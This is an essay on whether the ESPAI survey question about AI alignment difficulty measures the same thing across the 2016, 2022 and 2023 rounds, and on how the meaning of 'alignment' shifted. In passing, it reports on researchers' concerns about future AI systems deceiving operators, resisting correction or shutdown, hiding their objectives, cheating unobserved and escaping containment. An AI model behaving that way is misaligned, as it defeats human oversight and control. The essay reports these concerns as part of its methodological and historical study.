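# Whether questions about the difficulty of AI alignment measure the same thing over time

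## What it means for a question to measure the same thing twice

AI alignment is, roughly, the problem of getting artificial intelligence systems to do what people want. Since 2016, surveys have asked AI researchers how hard that problem is. The main series is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which the research group AI Impacts and its collaborators ran in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports that 33% of respondents in the first round rated the problem "harder" or "much harder" than other problems in AI. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports that 57% did in the 2023 round, which used nearly the same wording.

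The rise between those two figures may mean that researchers came to think alignment was harder. But the share could also have risen because they began to use the word "harder" more freely, because the question came to make them think of a different kind of machine, or because the survey reached different people. Psychologists and survey methodologists have studied this kind of problem for half a century, mostly with questionnaires about health, mood and working life, and most of their vocabulary applies here.

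### Items, constructs and referents

An *item* is one survey question with its answer options. On the ESPAI hardness item, respondents choose among five options from "much easier" to "much harder". The *construct* is what the survey's designers want the item to measure, here the difficulty of alignment as the respondent judges it. Nobody can observe a judgement directly, so statisticians represent it with a *latent variable*, an unobserved quantity that a model uses to explain the answers. Psychologists likewise infer a person's agreeableness from reports of warmth, kindness and consideration.

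Survey answers are easily confused with the construct they are meant to measure. People speak of "perceived difficulty" when they have observed only which boxes respondents ticked. Vanier, Oort and colleagues (2021), in *Response shift in patient-reported outcomes*, found this confusion in earlier theories of how patients rate their own health, and built their own model around distinguishing the score from what it is meant to measure.

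Another term that matters a good deal for alignment is the *referent*, the kind of AI system and the kind of failure that a respondent has in mind when answering. Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities*, point out that "alignment" names a relation, so anyone who uses the word needs to specify what is to be aligned and to what. They find that researchers answer both questions in incompatible ways. Some want to align whatever a future, highly capable system optimises for, and worry that the system will take control from humans. Others mean the measurable behaviour of a present-day model, which they compare with its developers' intentions. Still others look at deployed systems in their social setting and judge them by an outside moral standard.

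Two research programmes show how much referents can differ. One is *value learning*, in which an agent infers what humans value and acts on its inferences. The agent is usually a hypothetical future system, and the fear is that it will learn the wrong values, or learn the right ones imperfectly, and then pursue what it has learned very competently.

*Post-training* is the training that developers give a language model after pretraining, the long first phase in which the model learns to predict text. Its purpose is to shape the model's behaviour, for example with human feedback. The failures discussed here are false, toxic or unhelpful answers. Jha and colleagues quote the 2022 paper on OpenAI's InstructGPT model, which describes language models with these faults as "not aligned with their users".

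Two researchers who picture different kinds of system could both answer "harder" while agreeing about very little. They might also disagree about what progress looks like. Training a model to make up fewer facts counts as better alignment on the post-training view, but Jha and colleagues note that someone worried about a takeover may object to it because it makes the system more competent without making its aims any safer. If the kind of system respondents typically picture changed between two survey rounds, their answers could change too. ESPAI offers some protection because respondents first read a summary of an argument about advanced AI by the computer scientist Stuart Russell. This may keep what they picture more consistent than the word "alignment" alone would, though how much it does so would need to be tested.

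### The formal definition

*Measurement invariance* is the property that people with the same underlying judgement give the same distribution of answers whatever the year or group. The psychometrician Gideon Mellenbergh gave the general definition, which Adolf, Schuurman and colleagues (2014), in *Measurement invariance within and between individuals*, restate. For a survey repeated over the years it reads:

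$$f(y \mid h, t) = f(y \mid h) \quad \text{for every } h \text{ and } t$$

Here *y* is the answer the respondent ticks, *h* is the latent variable, which is how difficult the respondent judges alignment to be, and *t* is the year of the survey. The bar means "given", so *f*(*y* | *h*) is the probability distribution of answers among people whose judgement is *h*. If the item is invariant, the year can affect answers only through respondents' judgements, so among people who judge alignment equally hard, the same proportion tick "harder" in 2023 as in 2016.

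Two people with the same judgement can tick different boxes, since respondents hesitate, misread and round off. The definition requires only that they do so at the same rates in both years. *h* can also change over the years. But the condition must hold at every level of *h*. An item that works identically in both years for people who think alignment easy could still fail for those who think it very hard.

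Mellenbergh's original equation has, in place of *t*, any variable that might bias the answers, such as a respondent's sex, mood or wish to make a good impression. Adolf and colleagues infer that this variable can be time itself. *Scale length does matter*, a methodological paper on invariance tests, uses the same equation with group membership as the variable.

Vanier and colleagues give an everyday example of a question failing to measure the same thing twice. A man with chronic back pain rates it 5 out of 10, where 10 is the worst pain imaginable. He then has renal colic, which hurts far more than anything he had imagined, and afterwards he rates the same back pain 3. His back pain (*h*) hasn't changed, but his rating (*y*) has dropped by two points, and a doctor who saw only the two ratings would record an improvement.

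It helps to write out what a survey actually delivers, which is the share of respondents who gave each answer in a given year:

$$P(y \mid t) = \sum_h f(y \mid h, t)\; g(h \mid t)$$

Here *g*(*h* | *t*) is the proportion of respondents in year *t* who hold judgement *h*. Each published percentage therefore depends on both how people turn judgements into answers (*f*) and what judgements they hold (*g*). Under invariance, *f* is the same every year, so any change in the percentages beyond sampling error must come from *g*. Without invariance, many combinations of *f* and *g* produce the same percentages. Since nobody observes *h*, the answers to a single item cannot show whether *f* or *g* changed. Finding out requires further items, or evidence about how respondents read the question.

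Few people who report trends check whether their questions measured the same thing each time. *Time trends in adolescent depressive symptoms from 2010 to 2019 in Norway* reviews 20 recent trend studies on adolescent mental health. Eleven of them discussed whether changes in how adolescents report their symptoms could have biased the trend, and two tried to test for it.

### Alpha, beta and gamma change

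The standard way to classify the possibilities comes from research on organisational development, meaning planned efforts to change how workplaces run. Researchers gave employees a questionnaire before and after a programme and compared the averages. In 1976 Golembiewski, Billingsley and Yeager argued that a difference between the averages could reflect any of three kinds of change, which they called alpha, beta and gamma. *Comparison of Three Techniques to Assess Group-Level Beta and Gamma Change* (Schmitt, Pulakos and Lieblein, 1984) reproduces the 1976 definitions.

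**Alpha change** is a change in the level of the thing measured, while the measuring scale and the meaning of the thing stay the same. When the thing measured is an opinion, alpha change means that the opinion itself changed. Suppose a researcher reads several experiments in which models behaved well under test and badly elsewhere, and concludes that alignment is harder than she had thought. Her answer moves from "as hard as other problems" to "harder", but she has the same sort of system in mind and the same standard for "harder". Most readers assume this kind of change when they see a trend.

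**Beta change**, or recalibration, occurs when respondents use the answer scale differently while the thing they are judging stays the same. *The Measurement and Control of Beta Change* (Bedeian, Armenakis and Gibson, 1980) describes someone who rates a behaviour 2 on one occasion and rates the identical behaviour 3 on the next. For alignment, suppose a researcher judges the difficulty to be 5.5 out of 10 in both 2016 and 2023. In 2016 he ticks "harder" only for problems at 6 or above. By 2023 he has grown used to colleagues calling everything hard and ticks it for problems at 5 or above, so his answer changes even though his opinion of alignment has not.

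Bedeian and colleagues distinguish recalibration that moves every rating up or down by the same amount from recalibration that stretches the scale, widening some intervals and shrinking others. The second kind would occur if, for example, researchers came to reserve "much harder" for problems they consider hopeless but kept using the other four options as before.

**Gamma change** is *reconceptualisation*, a change in what respondents think they are judging. Bedeian and colleagues give the example of "peer leadership", which employees may understand quite differently after a training course has taught them about it. Comparing their ratings from before and after the course would then be close to meaningless. Similarly, a researcher asked about alignment in 2016 might picture a future agent that has learned the wrong values, and tick "much harder". In 2023 she reads the same words, thinks of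 a chatbot that invents references, and ticks "as hard as other problems". She is no more optimistic about the agent than before, and would have ticked "much harder" again if the interviewer had described it to her.

A question can stop measuring the same thing because its words change meaning over time. *Measuring minds across generations*, a theoretical paper on psychological tests, contrasts people born between 1928 and 1945, for whom a "friend" was someone nearby whom they met regularly, with people born from 1997 on, who may never meet a friend in person. The same score on a loneliness questionnaire can therefore reflect different social lives in the two groups. The paper also lists "depressed" as a word whose meaning has shifted from severe illness towards passing sadness. There is some evidence that questions using this word are not comparable over time. A Finnish study described in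 *Time trends in adolescent depressive symptoms from 2010 to 2019 in Norway* found that the item "feeling depressed" did not work in the same way among 15-year-olds across the years from 1994 to 2014.

There is a natural order for investigating the three kinds of change. *Longitudinal measurement invariance of the Dutch Outcome Questionnaire-45 in a clinical sample* (Jabrayilov, Emons and colleagues, 2017) looked for gamma change first and beta change second, since it makes little sense to ask whether people have kept the same scale for something they are no longer rating. If an investigator rules out both, any remaining change is alpha change.

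A change in the *comparison class*, the other problems against which respondents rate alignment, is hard to classify. The ESPAI item has respondents rate how hard the problem is "compared to other problems in AI". If those other problems became easier while alignment stayed the same, a careful respondent would move towards "harder". This is alpha change if the item is meant to measure relative difficulty, but not if it is meant to measure how hard alignment is in itself, since only the standard of comparison changed. The item's designers can settle this only by saying which they mean.

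The typology drew criticism early. Lindell and Drexler (1979), in *Issues in Using Survey Methods For Measuring Organizational Change*, used a contrived data set to examine a theory of change types and concluded that its implications had been substantially overstated. In 1980, Golembiewski and Billingsley themselves conceded that they could not specify what would count as beta change under the statistical procedure they used. When Schmitt and colleagues applied three detection methods to the same 110 students' ratings of a course, only two gave broadly similar conclusions. More recently, Vanier and colleagues have treated recalibration and reconceptualisation as ways scores can diverge from the construct, rather than as kinds of change in their own right.

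So the labels are more useful for deciding what to look for than for classifying every case, and sometimes investigators find very little. Among 450 Dutch psychotherapy patients, Jabrayilov and colleagues found no gamma change, and beta change in two items that was too small to matter in practice. Teachers who have just given lessons on bullying may notice more of it, which is a good reason to expect their reporting to shift. *An Analysis of Response Shifts in Teacher Reports* (Murray, Booth and colleagues, 2019) compared ratings of 802 children and found no sign that the lessons had changed how teachers reported.

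### Wrong answers and different respondents

Invariance concerns the link between a judgement and an answer, not whether the judgement is correct, so an item can consistently record a mistaken opinion. Grace and colleagues warn that researchers' predictions are not a reliable guide to the truth, and their results illustrate this. They asked some respondents when machines would outperform humans at every task, and others when machines could take over every occupation. In 2023 the aggregate forecasts gave even odds by 2047 for tasks and by 2116 for occupations, and the gap was also more than sixty years in 2016 and 2022. If the two phrases describe the same event, which Grace and colleagues consider arguable, at least one set of answers has been badly wrong in every round. Researchers may also be right about alignment in two different years and still give answers that nobody can compare.

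A change in who answers can also shift the results, with or without changing what the question measures. For the 2023 round, Grace and colleagues recruited from six publication venues, up from two in 2022, and about four times as many people took part. They saw no notable effect of the wider recruitment on opinion, but such an effect could have arisen in two ways. If the newcomers thought alignment was harder but used the scale and the words as everyone else did, *g* would differ between the rounds and *f* would not. Invariance would hold, and the shift in the percentages would reflect a real difference between the two groups, though no individual had changed their mind. If the newcomers came from subfields where "alignment" means something else, *f* would differ as well, and the item would fail in the same way as if a fixed group had reconceptualised the problem.

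Surveying the same people twice rules out a change in the sample as the reason their answers changed. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports a 2019 follow-up with respondents from the 2016 round. Their aggregate forecast of the year by which there would be an even chance of high-level machine intelligence, when machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, moved from 2062 to 2076. But a repeat interview cannot establish that respondents still understand the question as they did the first time. Golembiewski and his colleagues developed their typology for this kind of design, in which the same employees filled in the same form twice.

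## What researchers were asked from 2016 on, and what they answered

The ESPAI hardness question is the last of three questions that follow a passage by Stuart Russell. AI Impacts' *2016 ESPAI questions printout*, *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) and *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) use the same wording for the passage and questions, except for some shortened option labels in the 2023 results.

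### The passage and the three questions

Russell wrote the passage in 2014 for an online discussion of the "myth of AI". He is worried about machines that make very good decisions, not about machines becoming conscious. A good decision here is one with high expected utility, meaning a high average score on the function the machine is trying to maximise. That function may not match human values, which Russell calls "very difficult to pin down". He adds that any sufficiently capable system will prefer to keep itself running and to acquire computing power and other resources, because these help it carry out its task.

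Russell then claims that when a system controls *n* variables but optimises an objective that depends on only *k* of them, with *k* smaller than *n*, it will often push the remaining variables to extreme values, including some that people care about. For example, suppose a controller divides ten units of river water between a factory, *x*, and the river itself, *y*, so that *x* + *y* = 10, and its designers told it to maximise *x*. The best solution is *x* = 10 and *y* = 0, which leaves the river dry. The designers didn't want this, but they left the river out of the objective. Russell compares this to the stories of the genie and King Midas, in which "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want".

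Respondents then answer three questions, each with five options:

- **Importance:** "Do you think this argument points at an important problem?" The options run from "No, not a real problem" to "Yes, among the most important problems in the field".
- **Value:** how valuable it is to work on the problem "today", compared to other problems in AI, from "Much less valuable" to "Much more valuable".
- **Hardness:** how hard respondents think the problem is, again "compared to other problems in AI". The options are "Much easier", "Easier", "As hard as other problems", "Harder" and "Much harder".

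Survey respondents don't have to interpret the word "alignment", because it doesn't appear in the passage or the questions. "Aligned" appears once, where Russell says that the utility function may not be "perfectly aligned" with human values. Respondents rate "this problem" after reading a passage that describes an agent optimising a function.

Researchers could still interpret "this problem" as the difficulty of writing down human values, the difficulty of building a capable system that doesn't seek resources, or both. They might consider one much harder than the other. The hardness question also doesn't specify which "other problems in AI" to use for comparison, or what would count as solving this one.

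AI Impacts has changed its name for the problem, although the text has stayed the same. The heading above these questions is "Stuart Russell's problem" in AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) and in the 2022 results, but "The alignment problem" in the 2023 results. Grace and colleagues likewise report the answers under the question of how "worthy and hard" the alignment problem is. These headings come from the write-ups, and the 2016 questionnaire has no such heading above the passage. Someone who reads only the 2023 write-up could easily suppose that researchers had rated alignment in whatever sense the word had by then.

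### The answers

The 2016 percentages below come from a supplementary table in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, and the later ones come from AI Impacts' 2022 and 2023 results.

**Hardness, compared to other problems in AI (%)**

| Year | Much easier | Easier | As hard | Harder | Much harder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 7 | 19 | 42 | 23 | 10 |
| 2022 | 5 | 9 | 29 | 31 | 26 |
| 2023 | 3 | 10 | 30 | 36 | 21 |

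**Importance (%)**

| Year | Not a real problem | Not important | Moderately important | Very important | Among the most important |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 11 | 19 | 31 | 34 | 5 |
| 2022 | 4 | 14 | 24 | 37 | 21 |
| 2023 | 5 | 9 | 32 | 41 | 13 |

**Value of working on the problem today (%)**

| Year | Much less | Less | As valuable | More | Much more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 22 | 41 | 28 | 7 | 1.4 |
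| 2022 | 10 | 30 | 33 | 19 | 8 |
| 2023 | 8 | 22 | 39 | 22 | 9 |

The share answering "harder" or "much harder" was 33% in 2016 and 57% in both 2022 and 2023. The whole rise happened before the 2022 round closed on 3 August, so it cannot be explained by ChatGPT, which came out between the 2022 and 2023 rounds. The only sizeable change between those two rounds was that "much harder" fell five points and "harder" rose five.

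Answers to the other two questions also moved upwards between 2016 and 2022, but they diverged in 2023. The share calling the problem "among the most important" rose from 5% to 21% and then fell to 13%. The share who thought it more valuable or much more valuable to work on than other problems kept rising, from about 8% to 27% to 31%. So even in 2023, a majority thought the problem harder than others in AI, but fewer than a third thought it more valuable to work on.

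Sampling error cannot account for the 24-point rise in hardness. The published results for 2016 and 2022 give percentages for these three questions but not the number of people who answered them, and each respondent received only a random selection of the survey's questions. But even if only 100 people had answered the hardness question in each round, the 95% margin of error on the difference would be about 13 points. Whether chance could have produced the fall in "much harder" from 26% to 21% depends on how many people answered in 2022. In 2023, 1,274 people answered the hardness question, 1,322 the importance question and 1,321 the value question.

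Those counts also show that the survey put the hardness question to people who had just dismissed the problem. About 14% of those who answered the importance question in 2023, roughly 185 people, said the problem was not real or not important, yet only 48 fewer people answered the hardness question. It is hard to know what people mean by "easier" if they think there is nothing to solve. In 2016, 30% dismissed the problem and 26% called it easier or much easier than other problems. By 2023 those shares had fallen to 14% and 13%. If the two groups are largely the same people, part of the apparent rise in difficulty comes from fewer researchers rejecting Russell's argument. The totals don't show whether they are, but anyone could check by cross-tabulating the anonymised individual answers that AI Impacts has published for 2022 and 2023.

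### Disagreements about the 2016 figures

The hardness row for 2016, the first round, adds up to 101% because of rounding. It lists "much harder" at 10%, but people also quote 9%. The discrepancy could come from rounding a value near 9.5% or from a difference in data cleaning.

Reported figures also differ for a related question, on how much society should prioritise AI safety research. The share of 2016 respondents who wanted "more" or "much more" priority is 47% in the supplementary table of *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, 48% in its main text and 49% in AI Impacts' comparison of 2016 with 2022. Grace and colleagues report that a forecast from the 2022 round similarly moved by a year after small changes to the code and data cleaning. Differences like these, of one to three points, don't cast doubt on the rise in the hardness answers, but they are a reason not to base an argument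 on a two-point shift.

The supplementary table words two items differently from the 2016 questionnaire. For the hardness question, the table has "relative to other problems in the field", while the questionnaire has "compared to other problems in AI". For the fourth importance option, the table has "an important problem", while the questionnaire has "a very important problem". A reader who compared the table with the 2023 questions would wrongly conclude that the wording had changed.

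The 2016 questionnaire codes "a very important problem" as 5 and "among the most important problems in the field" as 4, so an analyst who treated the raw codes as a scale would rank the two highest answers in the wrong order. The codes for the hardness question run in the expected order.

### Who answered

All three rounds drew on researchers who had recently published at major AI venues. The two large machine learning conferences covered in every round were NeurIPS, formerly called NIPS, and ICML.

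| Round | Authors invited | People contacted | Responses | Response rate | Survey dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | NIPS and ICML, 2015 | 1,634 | 352 | 21% | 3 May to 28 June |
| 2022 | NeurIPS and ICML, 2021 | about 4,271 | 738 | 17% | 12 June to 3 August |
| 2023 | NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI, IJCAI and JMLR, 2022 | 18,459 | 2,778 | 15% | 11 to 24 October |

The first two rounds, in 2016 and 2022, used the same two conferences, but the conferences had grown in between. In 2016 the team set out to survey everyone who had published at them. In 2022 it wrote to a randomly chosen half, more than 4,000 people, because another survey was using the rest. The eligible population was therefore about five times as large as in 2016, so most of the people in it cannot have been eligible then. A small matched panel of earlier respondents also took part in 2022, but the 33% and 57% come largely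 from different people.

The 2023 expansion brought in a different kind of researcher. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Grace describes AAAI and IJCAI as covering a wider range of AI topics than the machine learning conferences do. Someone who works on automated planning or logic may have quite different "other problems in AI" in mind from someone who trains neural networks. Grace and colleagues concluded that the wider recruitment had made little difference, but they compared the NeurIPS and ICML authors with the whole sample on only some questions, and they do not say whether hardness was one of them. The hardness totals barely moved between 2022 and 2023, so any effect of the new venues was either small or offset by something else.

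The incentives also changed. In 2016 the team promised $250 to every tenth person who completed the survey. In 2023 it offered everyone $50 or an equivalent donation to charity, after a pilot in which people offered $50 responded much more often than people offered nothing. Payment may draw in people with no particular interest in the topic, which would make the sample more representative but could also make it different from the earlier one.

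In both 2016 and 2023, the team compared respondents with people who had not replied. The 2016 respondents had spent an average of 8.6 years in the field, against 11.1 for non-respondents, and had fewer citations. In 2023, people with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to respond as the average person contacted, and people working in industry were 61% as likely. Established researchers are somewhat underrepresented in both rounds. The two comparisons use different measures, so it is difficult to tell whether this bias stayed the same size. If it did, it would distort the percentages in each round without creating a trend between them.

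Researchers with strong views about AI risk might also be more likely to take part. The invitations were kept vague to prevent this, and in 2023 they described the topic only as "the future of AI progress". Few people dropped out after seeing the questions. About 95% of those who started the 2023 survey finished it, and on average 96% of those who saw an ordinary question answered it. Grace thinks AI safety researchers are probably more likely than others to respond, but argues that there are too few of them to matter much, since only 10.3% of respondents in 2023 said they had thought "a great deal" about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines.

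### What changed between the rounds

The survey's organizers have tried to keep it stable. In *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?*, Grace (2022) calls the second round "as similar to the 2016 one as practical", apart from a couple of new questions that asked directly about human extinction. The team also edited some descriptions of narrow tasks between 2016 and 2022 to keep them accurate.

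AI Impacts lists four notable differences between the 2022 and 2023 surveys: twice as many conferences (though the team's paper counts six venues in 2023 and two in 2022), some changes to the "order and flow" of the questions, a new version of the extinction question with a 100-year time limit, and several new questions. It also links to a fuller record of differences between the surveys. The changes between 2016 and 2022 are less well documented, even though nearly all the movement in the hardness answers happened in that period. AI Impacts' 2022 write-up still describes its list of those changes as "forthcoming".

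The definition of "AI safety research" in the question about society's priorities also changed. In 2016 and 2022 it gave four examples: making algorithms easier for humans to interpret, research on long-term existential risks, formal verification, and policy research. A new version in 2023 added a fifth, developing methods to find and reduce biases in AI models. This could matter a good deal, since a respondent who thinks of safety research as work on fairness may want more of it for reasons unrelated to Russell's argument.

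The team tested this change by randomly giving some respondents the old version and others the new one, then comparing their answers. The two groups differed by only 0.03 standard deviations, and a difference at least that large would occur by chance more than half the time (*p* = 0.564). Grace and colleagues therefore pooled the groups, so the longer definition appears in the 2023 results as though everyone had read it. In any case, the definition belongs to a separate question. That question came after the Russell questions in the 2016 questionnaire, so respondents would have rated hardness before seeing the definition.

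Changes in question order are a bigger concern for the hardness question. Russell's passage was in the sixth of the 2016 survey's seven numbered parts. By then respondents had answered questions about when machines would outperform humans at every task, and many had considered whether progress might become explosive. This probably encouraged them to picture a very capable future system.

In 2023 about half of respondents also rated their concern about eleven possible developments over the next thirty years, including false information, worsening inequality and biased systems. Those who did this before reading Russell's argument might have had more ordinary technology in mind. AI Impacts' summary of the changes doesn't describe how the reordering affected the Russell questions, so anyone comparing the rounds should check both questionnaires to see which questions respondents were shown and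 in what order.

The order of the answer options may also have changed. In the 2016 questionnaire, the hardness options begin with "Much easier", whereas AI Impacts lists the 2023 results starting with "Much harder". This may only reflect how the results are displayed. But if respondents in 2023 also saw the options reversed, it could have changed some answers, because people don't always read to the end of a list before choosing.

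In October 2025 Grace defended the survey's methods in the FAQ, arguing that the team had used "almost entirely identical questions every year" and could therefore report changes accurately. As far as wording goes, this holds up well for the Russell questions. AI Impacts also regards much of the 2019 follow-up survey as not directly comparable with its own, because the researchers who ran it reworded or altered many questions.

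But identical wording doesn't guarantee that a question measures the same thing over time. The FAQ's case for consistency is based on the questions themselves and doesn't address how respondents' understanding of them may have changed.

### After 2023

AI Impacts ran a fourth round in 2024. Grace described its results as "coming soon" in the FAQ, so the 2023 figures are the most recent in the tables above. If the fourth round kept the wording of the hardness question, its answers should be especially informative, because its respondents had lived with widely used chatbots for longer than those in any earlier round.

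Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 people with training or experience in machine learning about their familiarity with AI safety and their objections to it. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes a catastrophe.) He emailed 1,090 people, mostly NeurIPS authors but also PhD students, professional contacts and fellows of an AI safety programme, and about 10% responded.

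Field does not report a question about difficulty, but he defines AI alignment as "the challenge of ensuring AI systems reliably pursue human values and interests". The definition appears in an appendix of key terms, and it is not clear that respondents saw it. This definition is much broader than the problem in Russell's passage. It covers any AI system, including a chatbot that gives harmful medical advice, and does not mention a utility function, a drive to acquire resources or variables pushed to extremes. A survey question that paired it with ESPAI's five hardness options would be a new item, and its percentages would not belong in the same series as ESPAI's.

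His results do give some idea of what would happen if a survey asked about alignment by name. A third of his respondents had at most heard of "the AI alignment problem", while 47% said they knew it well or fairly well. More of them, 63%, had at most heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that capable agents will tend to pursue certain subgoals, such as self-preservation, whatever their main objective. This idea is one of the two main points in Russell's passage, which explains it in plain language without using the term. The ESPAI format can therefore get answers from many researchers who would know little about what was being asked if the survey used only technical terms.

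But explaining the idea does not make everyone accept it. Field found that 37% of respondents agreed that future AIs will be "tools without their own goals or drives", while 51% agreed that drives for self-preservation and control will emerge in sufficiently advanced systems. Someone who expects AI to remain a tool may understand Russell's passage as he intended and still think it describes no real problem.

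Field also tested whether a text like Russell's changes readers' views. He randomly gave each respondent one of four readings, one of which was an excerpt from the 2014 piece that ESPAI uses, and asked for their views before and after. Respondents found Russell's excerpt the most convincing, but beliefs shifted only slightly after any of the readings, and the data were too weak to establish an effect. This is mildly reassuring for ESPAI, because it suggests that respondents' answers are not simply a result of reading the passage. But only 87 people got past the reading stage, or about 22 per text, so Field could easily have missed a modest effect.

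## How to establish what "alignment" referred to at each date

The ESPAI hardness question does not contain the word "alignment", so a change in the word's meaning cannot have changed the question itself. But it could have changed what respondents thought of as they read the question. Finding out whether and when the meaning changed requires reading what researchers wrote at the time.

### Two questions to ask of a text

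The two questions that Jha and colleagues ask, what is to be aligned and to what, lead them to three concepts.

Under *task reliability*, an AI is aligned if it does what people want, and misaligned to the extent that its outputs are less than fully competent. Fine-tuning a language model to follow instructions aims at this kind of alignment. Under *social judiciousness*, a system is misaligned if its outputs create or worsen undesirable trends in the society that uses it. A recommender system that maximises clicks as its designers intended, but makes its users more polarised, would be reliable but still misaligned in this sense. Under *takeover avoidance*, a future, highly capable system is misaligned if it optimises for undesirable effects in the real world. Such a system would have an incentive to hide its objective until humans could no longer interfere.

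To establish what "alignment" meant at a given date, it helps to also record the time horizon and what each writer counts as failure. Writers are often vague about the target, and "human values" could fit all three concepts, but their examples of failure tend to be concrete. Someone who writes about agents that disable their off switches is thinking of a different kind of system from someone who writes about toxic text.

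Researchers who worry about takeover have no superhuman systems to experiment on, so they often study the "goals" or "preferences" of current models as a proxy, as Jha and colleagues point out. A paper about a present-day chatbot may therefore be part of research on takeover, and the system it studies and the system its authors worry about need separate entries.

Jha and colleagues also date the first appearance of the noun phrase "AI alignment" to around 2016, in work on takeover avoidance, and find that academics and companies took it up in the following years. They base this on their reading of texts. They acknowledge that they offer no keyword counts, citation analyses or surveys, and argue that one has to separate the concepts before one can count them. The earliest known example also shows only that the phrase was in use by that date, since someone may find an earlier one.

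People wrote about the problem before it was called "AI alignment". The mathematician Norbert Wiener warned in 1960 about machines given a purpose that people don't really desire, and researchers later wrote of "Friendly AI" and "the control problem". A search for only "AI alignment" would show research growing from almost nothing after 2016, even if the amount of work on the underlying problem had stayed the same.

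### From superintelligence to language models

The passage that ESPAI later borrowed appeared in Russell's *Of myths and moonshine* on 14 November 2014. Five weeks later the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on risks from advanced AI, released a research agenda, *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014; announced in *Our new technical research agenda overview*, 2014). In it, "aligned" describes a "smarter-than-human system that reliably pursues beneficial goals". By that definition, no system that existed in 2014 could count as aligned, however well it behaved.

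Soares and Fallenstein expect a misaligned system to seek resources humans are using, deceive its operators and resist correction. They don't think even extensive testing could rule this out, and they want a formal understanding of why the system will behave well. Value learning is one of their research problems because "beneficial" behaviour is hard to specify.

In June 2016, while the first ESPAI round was still open, Russell and three colleagues at Berkeley gave value alignment a mathematical form in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016). They started from inverse reinforcement learning, in which an algorithm observes a person's actions and infers their reward function by assuming that they act optimally. They saw two problems with using this method for alignment. A robot that adopted the reward function of someone who wants coffee would try to get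 coffee for itself, and a person who acts efficiently may be a poor teacher. They therefore described a game in which human and robot both receive the human's reward, but only the human knows what it is.

In one of their examples a person and a robot make office supplies. Let *θ*, between 0 and 1, be how much the person values a paperclip, and 1 − *θ* how much she values a staple, so that *p* paperclips and *q* staples are worth

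$$\theta p + (1-\theta)\,q$$

The person makes two items while the robot watches, and the robot then makes either 50 of each kind or 90 of one kind. Suppose that *θ* is 0.49 and that the robot starts by considering every value equally likely. If the person acts efficiently, she makes two staples, worth 1.02 to her, instead of one of each, worth 1.00. A robot that assumes she is acting efficiently infers that *θ* is below 0.5, estimates it at 0.25 on average, and makes 90 staples, worth 45.9. If she had made one of each, the robot would have inferred that she valued them equally and made 50 of each, worth 50.

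In the 2016 paper by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, misalignment can be as harmless as making too many staples. They mention the long-term future of AI, but also self-driving cars and personal assistants. So by 2016 the term already covered both near-term and long-term AI, at least among people who wrote about "value alignment".

In *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues (2016) focused on the long term. They wanted the behaviour of increasingly capable systems to match their operators' interests, and they rejected solutions that would fail once a system became much more capable than those of 2016. For example, a system asked to plan a search for a cure for Parkinson's disease might rent computing power, which its operators would accept, but it might also build so many robotic laboratories that they damaged the biosphere.

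Taylor and colleagues take their two main obstacles to alignment from Russell's 2014 text and quote the same two claims that ESPAI respondents read. This is good evidence that people who used the term "AI alignment" in 2016 meant much the same problem as the one in the survey.

Authors sometimes revise a text after its release, so a later copy may not have the original wording. Taylor and colleagues cite the 2014 agenda under a different title, *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, and a copy that still has the original title cites papers dated 2015. Those papers may have been forthcoming, or someone may have edited the agenda after its release. Before quoting the agenda's definition as usage from December 2014, one should compare it with an archived copy.

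In April 2018 the researcher Paul Christiano proposed defining an AI as aligned with its operator if it is trying to do what the operator wants. He compared it to a human assistant who tries hard but misunderstands an instruction or doesn't know a relevant fact. That assistant is aligned, and learning more would make her better at the job without making her more aligned. Christiano was concerned with powerful AI systems, but the definition is not limited to them.

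Later that year Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), most of them at DeepMind, asked in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* how to create agents that behave in accordance with the user's intentions. In their approach, a *reward model* learns from a user's feedback what the user approves of, and an agent then learns by trial and error to score well on that model. They wanted this to work eventually for agents with superhuman abilities. Their list of failures includes agents that prevent people from switching them off, cheat when nobody is watching or break out of containment. But they also call some existing measures misaligned, such as a standard score for machine translation, which gives poor results when a system optimises it directly.

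Leike and colleagues explain why the difficulty of alignment depends on which agent and task the term refers to. Alignment gets harder as the task becomes more complex and as the agent gains more ways to act and more opportunities to do damage. An agent that uses the internet has more ways to go wrong than a single robot arm, and cleaning a room offers more chances to break something than choosing music does. Higher performance can make alignment harder or easier, because a more capable agent may find more surprising ways to misbehave but may also be better at avoiding unsafe situations. A survey respondent who rates the difficulty of "the alignment problem" has to make assumptions about each of these factors.

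By March 2022, three months before the second ESPAI round opened, researchers had applied the same basic method to a commercial language model. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) started with OpenAI's GPT-3, which they considered misaligned because it could produce untruthful, toxic or unhelpful text. They hired about 40 contractors to write examples of good answers and rank the model's outputs. They fine-tuned GPT-3 on the examples, trained a reward model on the rankings, and used reinforcement learning to raise the scores the language model's answers got from the reward model. The contractors preferred answers from the resulting 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those from the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. On tasks where the answer should use only information in the prompt, InstructGPT models made things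 up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

Ouyang and colleagues say they aligned the model to the preferences of their contractors and of the researchers who wrote the instructions, not to any broader notion of "human values". Even the contractors agreed with one another only about 73% of the time.

Under Christiano's definition, a model isn't misaligned just because it makes up a fact out of ignorance, but Ouyang and colleagues include making up facts among the behaviours that alignment should remove. Christiano co-authored that 2022 paper, so a shift in usage doesn't have to come from new people entering the field.

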